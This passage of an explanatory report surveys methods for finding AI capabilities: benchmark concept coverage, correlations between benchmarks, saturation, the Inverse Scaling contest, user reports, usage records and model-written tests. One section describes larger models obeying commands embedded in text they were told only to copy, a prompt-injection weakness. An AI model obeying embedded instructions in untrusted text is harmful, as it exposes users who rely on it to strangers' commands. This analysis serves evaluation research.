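A coverage of 1 is average for that benchmark. Suppose a dictionary has only four concepts (football, addition, dates and polite refusals) with totals of 6, 3, 3 and 0. The average total is 3, so the concepts have coverages of 2, 1, 1 and 0. If polite refusals have a coverage of 0.4 in a second benchmark, their coverage across the pair is the mean of 0 and 0.4, which is 0.2.

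Bohacek and colleagues call a concept missing if its coverage across all the benchmarks is practically zero. They call the lowest tenth of the remaining concepts underrepresented and the highest tenth overrepresented. Because these cutoffs are relative, even a perfectly chosen set of tests would have underrepresented concepts. The "underrepresented" label is useful for deciding where to look, but the number of concepts that receive it doesn't measure how well the tests were chosen.

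They applied the method to ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, ethics and bias. A few concepts accounted for much of the coverage. The ten most covered included discussions of English Premier League football and a marker for the start of a new conversation, which probably reflects the prompts' format more than any choice of subject. Many of the least covered concepts concerned the assistant itself, such as keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play. The 314 missing concepts included regulatory compliance and the assistant explaining why it needs more information.

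Nearly every benchmark missed at least 30 percent of the concepts, but a benchmark doesn't need to cover unrelated concepts, such as football in a mathematics test. Bohacek and colleagues therefore used another language model to select the missing concepts that seemed relevant to each benchmark. For AGI Eval, a set of questions from human examinations, one of these was the need to assess evidence thoroughly and objectively. This shortens the list, but also makes it depend on which concepts the second model selects as belonging in the benchmark.

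Some of the findings are easy to check without relying on the dictionary. With a different model, Qwen3-4B, the method showed low coverage of compilation and computer security in SWE-Bench, and none of the benchmark's 12 software projects is a compiler or a security project. In MMLU, it showed almost no overlap between the concepts "Cuba" and "invasions or military conflict". Bohacek and colleagues reported, after a keyword search and a manual review, that MMLU had no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis. They also found none on the Arab Spring.

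Other findings cast doubt on the labels. When the dictionary came from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the concepts missing from all ten benchmarks included one labeled "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", even though two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, consist entirely of mathematics problems. The feature probably responds to something much narrower than its label suggests. Before reporting a missing concept as a gap, a tester should therefore read the benchmark, as Bohacek and colleagues did with MMLU.

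The broad themes in the results are more reliable than the lists of individual concepts. When Bohacek and colleagues analyzed Llama with a dictionary from Gemma 2, a smaller model, the themes were similar but the concepts did not match one to one. The coverage scores hardly changed when they randomly dropped a fifth of the items, but this shows only that the scores are stable for one dictionary.

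The same concepts can help find a model's weaknesses. For each concept, Bohacek and colleagues average the model's scores on the items, giving more weight to items that activate the concept strongly. Qwen3-4B did poorly on a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names". To test this, they gave it one logic problem ten times with two unnamed characters and ten times with the characters named Omar and Mahmoud. It answered correctly 8 times without names and 3 times with them. This suggests a real weakness but gives little evidence about foreign names in particular, because they did not try common English names. A concept's score can also be low because the concept tends to appear in the hardest questions.

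The main limit for studying emergence is that the dictionary contains only concepts the model already represents. Bohacek and colleagues state that the method cannot detect any others. A small model's dictionary could therefore lack the concepts that first appear in larger models, and even the largest model's dictionary would lack those that only later models will form.

The coverage score also measures what the test items are about, which can differ from what the model has to do to answer them. A question about the history of chess and a request to find the best move might activate many of the same concepts, but only the second tests whether the model can play.

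### Whether a few tests are enough

These gaps would matter less if a handful of scores could predict all the others. There is good evidence that they can predict many. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe each model by a single number, its capability $C_m$, and each benchmark by a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

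Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid from the forecasting methods above. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above that difficulty scores 88 percent and a model one unit below it scores 12 percent.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It explained an average of 71 percent of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. These percentages measure how well the formula fits the scores used to create it, so its predictions for a new benchmark could be worse.

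It also had clear exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different skills.

Zhu tested the idea more strictly by predicting scores on a benchmark from the other benchmarks alone. Across the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The average of the other 11 scores explained 77 percent of the variation on benchmarks of economically useful work, while three separate factors explained 81 percent. This gain was small but statistically clear with the methods that predicted best, but the average did better than the three factors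 with methods based on decision trees.

But when Zhu held out one of the four economic benchmarks, the other three remained among the predictors. Leaving out all four at once would have been a harder test, and Zhu acknowledges not doing this. The result therefore shows only that one test of professional work can be predicted from a set that includes similar tests.

Part of the correlation also arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly in a group of children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, but shoe size wouldn't help identify the best reader in a class of ten-year-olds. In Zhu's data, adjusting for release date reduced the main factor's share of the common variation from 75 to 60 percent. With only 96 configurations, the size of this drop is very uncertain and could be zero.

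Both studies also have the selection problem, because they measure correlations between benchmarks that people chose to build and run. Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning and is far from covering all economically useful tasks. Correlations may be equally high elsewhere, but high correlations among these tests are not evidence of that.

Even with a perfect correlation, researchers could not predict when a jump will come, because they can estimate a benchmark's difficulty $D_b$ reliably only once some models do well on it. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them yet. For a task that nobody has tested, $D_b$ is unknown, so researchers can't tell from a model's overall capability whether it can do the task.

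Saxon and colleagues use an animal example to show what a general ranking can miss. In experiments, the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, learned faster than chimpanzees that it was best to eat the less reliable of its food sources first. Tests of general intelligence would surely rank the fish below the chimpanzees. Researchers discovered its skill only because they built a test around a problem the fish faces in the wild.

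So a few tests may be enough to decide which of two models is generally stronger, but not to list what either one can do. With Zhu's method, a tester can decide whether a new test is worth adding by predicting its scores from the existing tests. If the predictions are poor, the new test may measure something the others leave out, but the tester first has to rule out noisy scoring, which would also make the predictions poor.

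### When a test has no room left for improvement

A test can also stop revealing new abilities because models have become too good at it, which is called saturation. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a small gain in capability raises the score most when the score is 50 percent. At 97.6 percent, the same gain raises it less than a tenth as much.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. The best score on it rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in 14 months. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give two later scores on the original problems. The three scores on the corrected set come from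 OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, as reproduced by Vellum, a software company.

| Model | Set of problems | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | about 5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Corrected | 73.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Corrected | 87.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6 |

The upper and lower halves of the table are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI then corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, which left 43, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If correct answers to all 19 of those problems would have been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 percent on the original 50. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent may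 therefore have been closer to the maximum than it appeared, and part of the rise in the table comes from the corrections.

The original scores were also imprecise near the bottom. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. With so few successes, a difference of one or two problems between models meant little.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring, along with their solutions, which could have given OpenAI's models an unfair advantage. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro show no sign of one. It solved 25 percent of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55 percent of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison does not cover Astra.

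OpenAI writes in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model saturates the test. Each of the 43 problems is worth a little over two points, so a score of 97.6 percent leaves room for about one more correct answer. According to QbitAI, Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A future model could be far better at research mathematics and get almost the same score.

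Zhu cites a review by Akhtar and colleagues (2026) that found saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks, with older ones more likely to be affected. A saturated benchmark can still be useful for studying smaller models. Saxon and colleagues note that GPT-4 came close to a perfect score on GSM8K with special prompting. The largest Delphi model scored only 25.9 percent, so researchers can still use GSM8K to study how mathematical ability develops with scale, even though it no longer distinguishes the best models.

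When the strongest models saturate a test, builders usually replace it with a harder one that those models fail. This makes room to measure new improvements, but it also adds more tasks on which models still score at chance. In the invented example, each replacement would move the share of jumps in the collection away from 5 percent and toward 12.5 percent. A harder mathematics test also covers only mathematics, so it could not reveal an ability that models had acquired in a field without tests.

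## Searching for unknown abilities with open calls, users and usage records

An evaluation team can test only the tasks its members think of. To widen the search, it can invite outsiders to submit tests, follow up on user reports, or study records of what people ask a model to do.

### A contest for tasks that get worse with scale

The Inverse Scaling Prize asked the public for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), who ran the contest, explain in *Inverse Scaling* that predicting human text differs from most of the tasks people give a model, so a model that gets better at prediction could get worse at some of those tasks.

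Each entrant submitted at least 300 prompts with correct answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and plots of GPT-3's scores by model size. The organizers offered one prize of $100,000, five of $20,000 and ten of $5,000.

An entrant could have skewed the results, deliberately or by accident, by keeping only the items on which GPT-3 happened to get worse, so the organizers also ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. A wrong answer key would also make scores fall, because a model that improves on a true-or-false test appears to decline if its labels are swapped. To rule this out, paid workers answered at least 50 items from each winning task, and they agreed with the key on 98 to 100 percent of them.

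The contest drew 50 entries in its first round and 49 in its second, some of them improved versions of earlier ones. Eleven won the smallest prize. The organizers awarded none of the larger prizes, mainly because entrants had not shown convincingly that failing their tasks would matter in the real world. Since every entrant was looking for a task on which scores fall with scale, the share of winning entries doesn't show how common such tasks are.

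McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winners by four suspected causes:

| Suspected cause | Winners | Example | Wrong answer that larger models favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the prompt | 4 | End the quote "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | "fonder" |
| The model imitates flaws in its training text | 1 | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | No |
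| An easier task gets in the way | 4 | "A beagle is not a type of" dog or pigeon? | Dog |
| The solved examples mislead | 2 | Was it right to take a bet with terrible odds that happened to pay off? (In the examples, every good bet wins and every bad one loses.) | Yes |

The drop in scores on the logic task in the second row, from near 100 percent for small models to near zero for large ones, doesn't show that larger models lost an ability. The correct answer to every item was "Yes", so a small model that always answered "Yes" would get a perfect score without using any logic.

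### New abilities that lower a score

Small models scored at about chance on the beagle questions. Many model families fell below chance once training compute passed about 10²² FLOP, apparently because those models could handle the question format but answered as if the "not" were absent. Each question has two options, so every wrong answer to the negated question is the right answer to the original. If accuracy on the negated questions falls from 50 to 20 percent, the share of answers that would be right without the "not" rises from 50 to 80 percent. The same change would look like an ordinary emergent ability on a benchmark of the original questions.

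A score well below chance can therefore mean that a model has learned to do something other than the scored task. Testers who look only for rising scores would miss this.

Another winning task showed this with more serious consequences. The model had to repeat or capitalize sentences without obeying any commands in them, such as an order to list the Seven Dwarves. The loss on the correct output fell until about 10²¹ FLOP, as models learned to copy, and then rose as larger ones began to follow the embedded commands. Some of the highest losses came from large models that developers had fine-tuned to be helpful or to follow instructions. A test of instruction-following could count the same change as progress, but it is a security problem for any company whose model reads e-mails from strangers. (Part of the rise could also come from growing confidence in wrong answers, because this task used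 only the loss.)

### Curves that turned upward again

The contest's models went up to 280 billion parameters. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the same eleven tasks on PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores kept falling on only four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

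Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the easier one that distracts from it, medium-sized models do the easier task, and large models learn to ignore it. If so, the recovery in large models is an emergent ability. This explanation fits the beagle questions well, but they call it speculative and did not test it.

The term "U-shaped" also covers some very partial recoveries. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on three of the six tasks, including the beagle questions and the famous quotes. Because there were only four model sizes, some of the upturns depend on a single model. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on the logic task but did worse than every GPT-3 model on the quotes.

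The prompt also affected how scores changed with model size. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one solved example, three of the four falling curves became U-shaped and the fourth became flat. An example with written reasoning made scores rise steadily with size on four tasks, though on one of them this was because the smaller models had got worse. Examples didn't always help in the contest's own tests, where they lowered every model's scores on a task about rounding numbers.

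Extending the falling curves beyond 280 billion parameters would have given wrong predictions for more than half of these tasks. The direction of a trend can be as hard to predict as the position of a jump. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looks for the same pattern in reasoning length rather than model size, and introduces tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

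Entrants submit what the brief asks for, which limits what a contest can find. This contest did not reward tasks on which large models suddenly succeeded. The required GPT-3 plots also favored tasks on which scores declined within GPT-3's range of model sizes, regardless of what happened outside that range. Every winning task had either a fixed list of options or one correct continuation, so the contest revealed little about long essays or work with tools. A contest seeking sudden improvements could reward tasks that the available models fail and a larger, private model passes, but only a developer with such a model could judge the entries.

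### Abilities that users found first

Users can discover abilities without being asked to look for them. The best-documented case is step-by-step reasoning. According to Gwern, a writer and early GPT-3 user, people playing with the model in July 2020, some of them through the text adventure game AI Dungeon, noticed that it failed most multiplication problems, as its developers had reported. They found that it could solve such problems if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the steps. Gwern described this at the time as an emergent capability that GPT-2 had lacked. Several academic groups later rediscovered the method under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain-of-thought".

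In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the researcher Andy Matuschak notes that the best-known academic paper on the method came about a year and a half after the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 had been publicly released while much more capable than its testers thought, and he doubts that anyone can reliably evaluate a model's capabilities before release. The case more firmly supports the narrower conclusion that the developers' published arithmetic tests missed an ability that amateurs found within weeks.

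A second case comes from Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, whose account appears in a news report that Matuschak quotes in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*. OpenAI noticed during training that GPT-3 could write Python, but learned only from a user's tweet that it could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. He was in a position to know what OpenAI had noticed, but he doesn't say how often the websites worked. This discovery also seems less surprising than the first, because a model that writes Python might be expected to write some JavaScript.

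### Telling a discovery from an anecdote

If a model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 tries and a million people each try it once, about 100 of them will see it succeed, and they are the most likely to post a screenshot. A single impressive output therefore shows only that the success rate is above zero. It doesn't show even that if the user edited the output or the model copied it from the web.

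To check a user's claim, a tester needs the exact prompt and the version of the model. The tester then writes new problems of the same kind, decides in advance how many times to run each one, and counts both successes and failures. The tester also runs the same problems with an ordinary prompt to measure how much the user's method adds.

A user who rejects each wrong step in a dialogue and asks for another is doing part of the arithmetic, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model can do it alone. Kojima and colleagues removed this doubt for step-by-step reasoning by showing that one fixed sentence, with no human guidance, raised accuracy sharply. Users of a single product usually can't check whether smaller models lack an ability, so they can't tell whether it is emergent.

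Users also miss some abilities, because they try what they already want. Players of a text adventure are likely to discover that a model can stay in character, and web developers are likely to discover that it can write JavaScript. Few people outside a laboratory would check whether it can recognize that it is being tested. Gwern thinks standard benchmarks miss much of the diversity of what GPT-3 can do, and so urges readers to look at samples of its writing. Reading samples widens the search, but the samples still reflect the interests of whoever wrote the prompts.

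### Sorting conversations that nobody reads

Developers also hold records of millions of conversations, most of which users never post. Reading them would violate people's privacy, so Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built a system that lets language models do the reading. It introduced the system in *Clio* (2024) and now calls it Anthropic Insights. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, describes the main steps:

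1. A language model extracts one fact from each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out names and other personal details.
2. The system groups similar requests into clusters, each with a short summary.
3. It deletes clusters that contain too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. Another language model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

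The third step protects unusual users, but it also hides rare uses of the model. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a cutoff of 50 would delete any request that appears in fewer than one in 5,000 conversations. Few people use a newly discovered ability at first, so the players who guided GPT-3 through multiplication in July 2020 might well have been too few to meet the cutoff.

Researchers can also ask their own question about every conversation, such as what type of guidance the person wants. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups each did this with about 250,000 conversations. The groups saw only the final categories and their percentages. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read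 the originals.

Anthropic's own staff deal with this by revising their questions for weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, a public set of conversations with more casual and creative requests than Claude usually receives, and some questions that worked there failed on real Claude conversations. Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These made up less than 5 percent of the categories in each study, but outsiders looking for dangerous abilities would particularly want to see them.

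### What recent records show

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), published in November, covers 207,000 research sessions. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the share of Claude sessions for several research tasks, along with the share of working time that researchers spend on them. Dividing the first by the second shows where use is unusually high or low:

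| Research task | Share of Claude sessions | Share of researchers' time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and communication | 32 percent | 16 percent | 2.0 |
| Data analysis | 33.7 percent | 27.6 percent | 1.2 |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 4.2 percent | 7.1 percent | 0.6 |
| Data collection | 11.5 percent | 28.6 percent | 0.4 |

A low ratio can have several causes. Much data collection takes place in laboratories and requires physical work that a chat program can't do. Scientists may also have tried Claude for hypotheses and disliked the results, or never thought to try it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) adds that the scientists in an accompanying survey ranked ideas and data gathering higher in importance to their results.

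The study found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, rather than on the problems they call hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). This makes the records a poor place to look for unknown abilities. If people mostly give a model tasks it is known to do well, the records mostly confirm what people already believe about it.

Use is also becoming more varied. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude's website made up 19 percent of traffic in February 2026, down from 24 percent three months earlier. More of the traffic now comes from less common tasks, which benchmark builders may not have considered.

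### Comparing use with what benchmarks test

A tester can compare usage records with benchmarks by sorting conversations and benchmark items into the same list of tasks. Tasks that are common in the records but have no benchmark are good candidates for a new test. The list has to be detailed, because "data analysis" includes both averaging a column and designing a new statistical model.

A rough comparison of usage records with benchmarks suggests gaps in what the benchmarks cover. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classifies Claude conversations by what they produce, excluding its coding tool. Explanations make up 17 percent, documents and reports 15 percent, and guidance 11 percent. Exact match can score very little of the output in this combined 43 percent. Code and technical work, which has many benchmarks, makes up about a sixth of conversations.

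Frequent requests for a task don't show that a model can do it, since a thousand people may ask for legal guidance and get bad advice. Anthropic's January edition includes a measure of success, but the company obtains it by asking Claude about the transcripts. Someone has to score the answers independently before the records can support a claim about ability.

The Economic Index also compares use with what people think is possible. "Observed exposure" is the share of an occupation's tasks that already appear in Claude's usage records, and "theoretical exposure" is the share a language model could in principle do. The June edition adds a survey of about 9,700 users, who estimated how much of their work AI could do on its own. Their estimates were systematically higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure.

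The gap between the survey and the records could reflect abilities that people know about but the records miss. Anthropic suggests more simply that not everyone in an occupation does all its tasks, and that the survey reached people who use AI more than most. Theoretical exposure doesn't settle the matter either, because it depends on someone's judgment of what a language model could do.

Usage records also contain only what people thought to ask. If someone had given GPT-3 a multiplication problem in 2020, got a wrong answer and given up, the records would have shown a failure. Until somebody asked the model to work in steps, the records would not have shown that it could solve the problem that way.

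## Searching for unknown abilities with models that write the tests

A language model can write and run thousands of tests for a few cents each, including tests of tasks that no user has requested. Researchers call these model-written evaluations. One model, the scientist, invents the tests, and another, the subject, takes them. In the simplest version, people choose the topics and the scientist only writes the questions. If the scientist also chooses the topics, the process becomes a search through the space of possible tasks.

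### Searching for the topic of a benchmark

One way to get test questions is to have a model write them from memory. LM-Examiner, an earlier system, did this, but its questions were too easy. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChatGPT answered more than 97 percent of them correctly. A model working from memory can't reliably supply correct answers to questions that are too hard for it.

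Li and colleagues therefore gave their scientist model, a version of GPT-4, information that the subject models did not have. GPT-4 wrote history questions from Wikipedia articles and used Python to calculate the answers to mathematics questions. ChatGPT scored only about 60 percent on these datasets.

AutoBencher also searches for topics within a broad field such as history or economics. In each round, the scientist model proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each. One subject model answers them, and its scores go into the scientist model's next prompt. If the subject scored 90 percent on the Second World War and 70 percent on the history of science, the scientist model can look for topics more like the second. After eight rounds, the system picks the topic with the highest value of

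$$\text{novelty} + \text{difficulty} + 10 \times \text{separability}$$

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, and separability is the average distance between each model's score and the mean score. For novelty, the system predicts the models' scores on the new questions from their scores on existing benchmarks. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores.

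Suppose existing benchmarks predict that four models will finish in the order A, B, C, D. If C and D swap places, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8, so novelty is 0.2. If A comes last and the others keep their order, the correlation is −0.2 and novelty is 1.2.

Some results differed sharply from those on human-written tests. Google's Gemini Pro ranked 6th on average on human-written economics tests but 16th on model-written questions about Fordism, the system of mass production. A much smaller open model, OpenChat-3.5, rose from 8th to 2nd. In history, the best model's error rate rose from 10 percent on human-written questions to 44 percent on the new ones. But on multilingual questions, the best model's error rate fell from 61 to 11 percent.

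A search for surprising rankings will find some by luck, because a score of 50 percent on 50 questions has a standard error of 7 percentage points. AutoBencher reduces this problem by writing a new, larger set of questions on the winning topic. Human raters found errors in about 5 percent of the questions and answers, but a question can also be unclear. For example, one sample question on the Permian extinction, a topic on which Gemini Pro did worse than expected, asks for the ratio of two kinds of carbon "below normal", and it is hard to tell what answer is expected.

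An AutoBencher run costs only about $15, but the system is better suited to finding weaknesses than to finding unknown abilities. Its difficulty term favors topics on which every model does badly. In knowledge-based fields, it is also limited to topics whose Wikipedia articles have at least 500,000 views, which rules out most obscure skills.

### How Automated Capability Discovery works

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, described a more open search. Their scientist model can propose a task in any field that works as text, and both successes and failures count as discoveries. The system repeats the following steps:

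1. It keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. It shows the scientist model one of these tasks in full, with summaries of some others.
2. The scientist model writes a new task as a short Python program. The program contains two test items, the instructions for the subject model, and a scoring function that returns 0 or 1. For answers that a program can't easily score, such as short stories, the function asks GPT-4o to act as a judge.
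3. The system tries the task on the subject model and shows the result to the scientist model, which can fix mistakes or change the difficulty. This can happen up to five times.
4. Another model converts a description of the task into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar tasks have similar lists. The system finds the five nearest tasks in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new".
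5. The subject model attempts the task five times, reasoning in writing before it answers. The pass mark is 60 percent. The archive records a pass as an ability and a fail as a failure.

The embedded description includes whether the subject model passed, so a familiar task with an unexpected result is more likely to count as new.

Each claimed ability is tested with only two items, so passing them is weak evidence that the model can handle others of the same kind. With only five attempts per item, chance also has a large effect on the result. If three successes are enough to pass, a model that succeeds 40 percent of the time on an item will pass it about a third of the time.

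### Following one task through the search

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. In one of the tasks it proposed, the subject had to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.", capitalize the first letter of each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat".

The task passed the novelty filter and entered the archive. GPT-4o answered "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The". Lu and colleagues present this as a surprising failure to follow simple instructions, because the answer does not contain "cat".

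However, the answer may be correct. After the second step, the sentence contains "Dog". Ordinary replacement in Python is case-sensitive, so replacing "dog" would leave the sentence unchanged. Most people would probably write "Cat", but either answer fits the instructions. Putting the replacement first would have removed the ambiguity.

In another, much clearer failure, GPT-4o was asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. It answered 10, but the correct answer is 12.

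A third example comes from a run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist. The instructions asked GPT-4o to make a cipher from ten color words, but the answer in the paper uses ten animal words. Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o ignored the instructions. Yet the answer encodes the message correctly, letter by letter. Since every task has two items, the second item may have asked for animal words, and the paper may show the answer to the second item with the instructions for the first.

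At least two of the published successes have the same kind of mismatch. In one, the instructions ask for a sentence in the constructed language Lojban, but the answer is in Ithkuil, another constructed language. These may be mistakes in preparing the examples, in which case the original scores could still be right, but a tester can find out only by checking the saved outputs.

### What 5,000 rounds found

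In 5,000 rounds, GPT-4o produced 1,330 tasks that passed the novelty filter. Lu and colleagues grouped them into 25 clusters. These are the results for some of them:

| Cluster | Tasks | Passed by GPT-4o (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and social situations | 61 | 100 |
| Legal texts and contracts | 41 | 100 |
| Recipes | 32 | 100 |
| Writing and debugging code | 60 | 95.0 |
| Logic, language and geometry puzzles | 104 | 70.2 |
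| Advanced mathematics | 31 | 54.8 |

GPT-4o passed about 89 percent of the tasks across all 25 clusters. The experiment cost $450, or about 9 cents per round. Most proposals failed the novelty filter, so each new task cost about 34 cents, far less than paying people to write tests.

Lu and colleagues then paid people who had experience with language models to review some of the tasks. They judged 92.2 percent of the tasks to be clear and valid. To compare the reviewers' scoring with the automatic scoring, Lu and colleagues calculated an F1 score, which combines two measures of agreement. Precision is the share of automatic passes that people also accept, and recall is the share of answers accepted by people that also pass automatically. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

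$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The result was 0.86. This sounds high, but F1 can be misleading when most answers are correct. If people accepted 75 percent of the answers, a judge that passed everything would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.86. (Lu and colleagues call their graphs of F1 "class-balanced", so they may have adjusted for this.)

The automatic scoring was slightly too generous overall and agreed least with people on very difficult tasks, where a pass would be most interesting. As tasks got harder, the share of answers that people accepted fell steeply, while the automatic pass rate stayed about the same.

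The judge can also be too strict. GPT-4o correctly solved the equation $2x^2 + 3x - 5 = 0$ with the answers 1 and −2.5, but the judge marked the answer wrong.

One of the highlighted successes is a wrong answer. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views, and it described a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5. Those dimensions appear inconsistent. The side view also showed a rectangle with a triangle on top, so the object could not be a simple pyramid. A reviewer could easily miss these errors, especially since the survey allowed only two minutes per task.

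Deciding which results were surprising also took human work. The reviewers called about 37 percent of the outcomes surprising, which was too many to be useful, and GPT-4o's predictions of what would surprise people often seemed wrong to Lu and colleagues, so they chose the examples by hand.

After 5,000 rounds, about 20 percent of proposals still passed the novelty filter, so the search had not run out of tasks that GPT-4o classified as new. This doesn't show how many abilities remained to be found, because a more lenient filter would let through more small variations.

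### Why the search inherits the scientist model's limits

The scientist model can only test for abilities it can propose. It also needs a way to score the answers, but this limits it less, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a short program can check a completed Sudoku even if the model that wrote the program couldn't solve the puzzle. No equally simple program can check a legal argument or a new mathematical proof.

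Lu and colleagues ran the search three times with different seeds, for 500 rounds each, and the tasks were spread over roughly the same subjects. They see this as evidence that the search gives a stable picture of the subject model's abilities. It could also mean that the same scientist model keeps thinking of the same things. Changing one model at a time helps distinguish between these explanations:

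| Scientist | Subject | New tasks | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

The broad task categories stayed similar when Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, became the subject, but changed much more when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the scientist. Many of Sonnet's tasks concerned invented languages, artificial consciousness, or links between biology and computing. The choice of topics in these runs therefore seems to depend more on the scientist model than on the model it tests.

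GPT-4o applied the novelty filter in all three runs, so Claude's larger number of tasks did not come from changing the filter's model. But the larger number doesn't mean that Claude searched twice as much of the task space. Nine of its 46 clusters, with 633 tasks or 22 percent of the total, have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling. None of the cluster names mentions recipes, humor or legal texts, which had their own clusters when GPT-4o was the scientist.

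Unusual tasks are also harder to score. It isn't clear what a correct quantum-inspired story would be, so GPT-4o's 95 percent pass rate on those tasks is weak evidence of any particular ability.

Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models. This broadens the search, but models trained on similar text may still miss the same abilities. The problem is most serious for a new model that is stronger than all earlier ones. An older scientist model may not propose tests for what the new one can do, or may be unable to recognize a correct answer. The new model could test itself, but it may not propose tests for every ability it has.

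The experiments used models from 2024. Lu and colleagues expected newer reasoning models to be much better scientists. Better models could write harder tasks and make fewer scoring mistakes, but they would still propose only some of the possible tasks.

### Changing the models as well as the tasks

Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, extended the method so that the subject models change too. They start with at least three fine-tuned versions of the same base model, such as one for mathematics, one for code and one for general use. The system creates new models by merging pairs of them. If $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's parameters and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for those of the two parents, the merged model has the parameters

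$$\theta_0 + w(\theta_1 - \theta_0) + (1-w)(\theta_2 - \theta_0)$$

where $w$ sets the share of the first parent. The system then adds some random changes and tests the new models on the current tasks. It keeps models that do well, with a preference for those that solve different tasks from the others.

The scientist model can write a harder task if most models pass the current one, an easier task if most fail, or a new variation. It also tries to solve each task itself, which helps it find mistakes in the scoring program. Another model compares the task with its three nearest neighbors in the archive.

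Three expert reviewers judged 97.8 percent of a sample of 47 generated tasks correct. They considered 69 percent of these tasks unlike standard benchmark tasks, compared with 10 percent of the 49 real benchmark tasks they reviewed.

The evidence for new abilities is weaker. Dai and colleagues measure a group of models by its coverage, which here means the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in the group answers correctly. (This is different from how much of the task space a set of tests reaches.) On a test with four options per question, eight models that guess independently would have a coverage of

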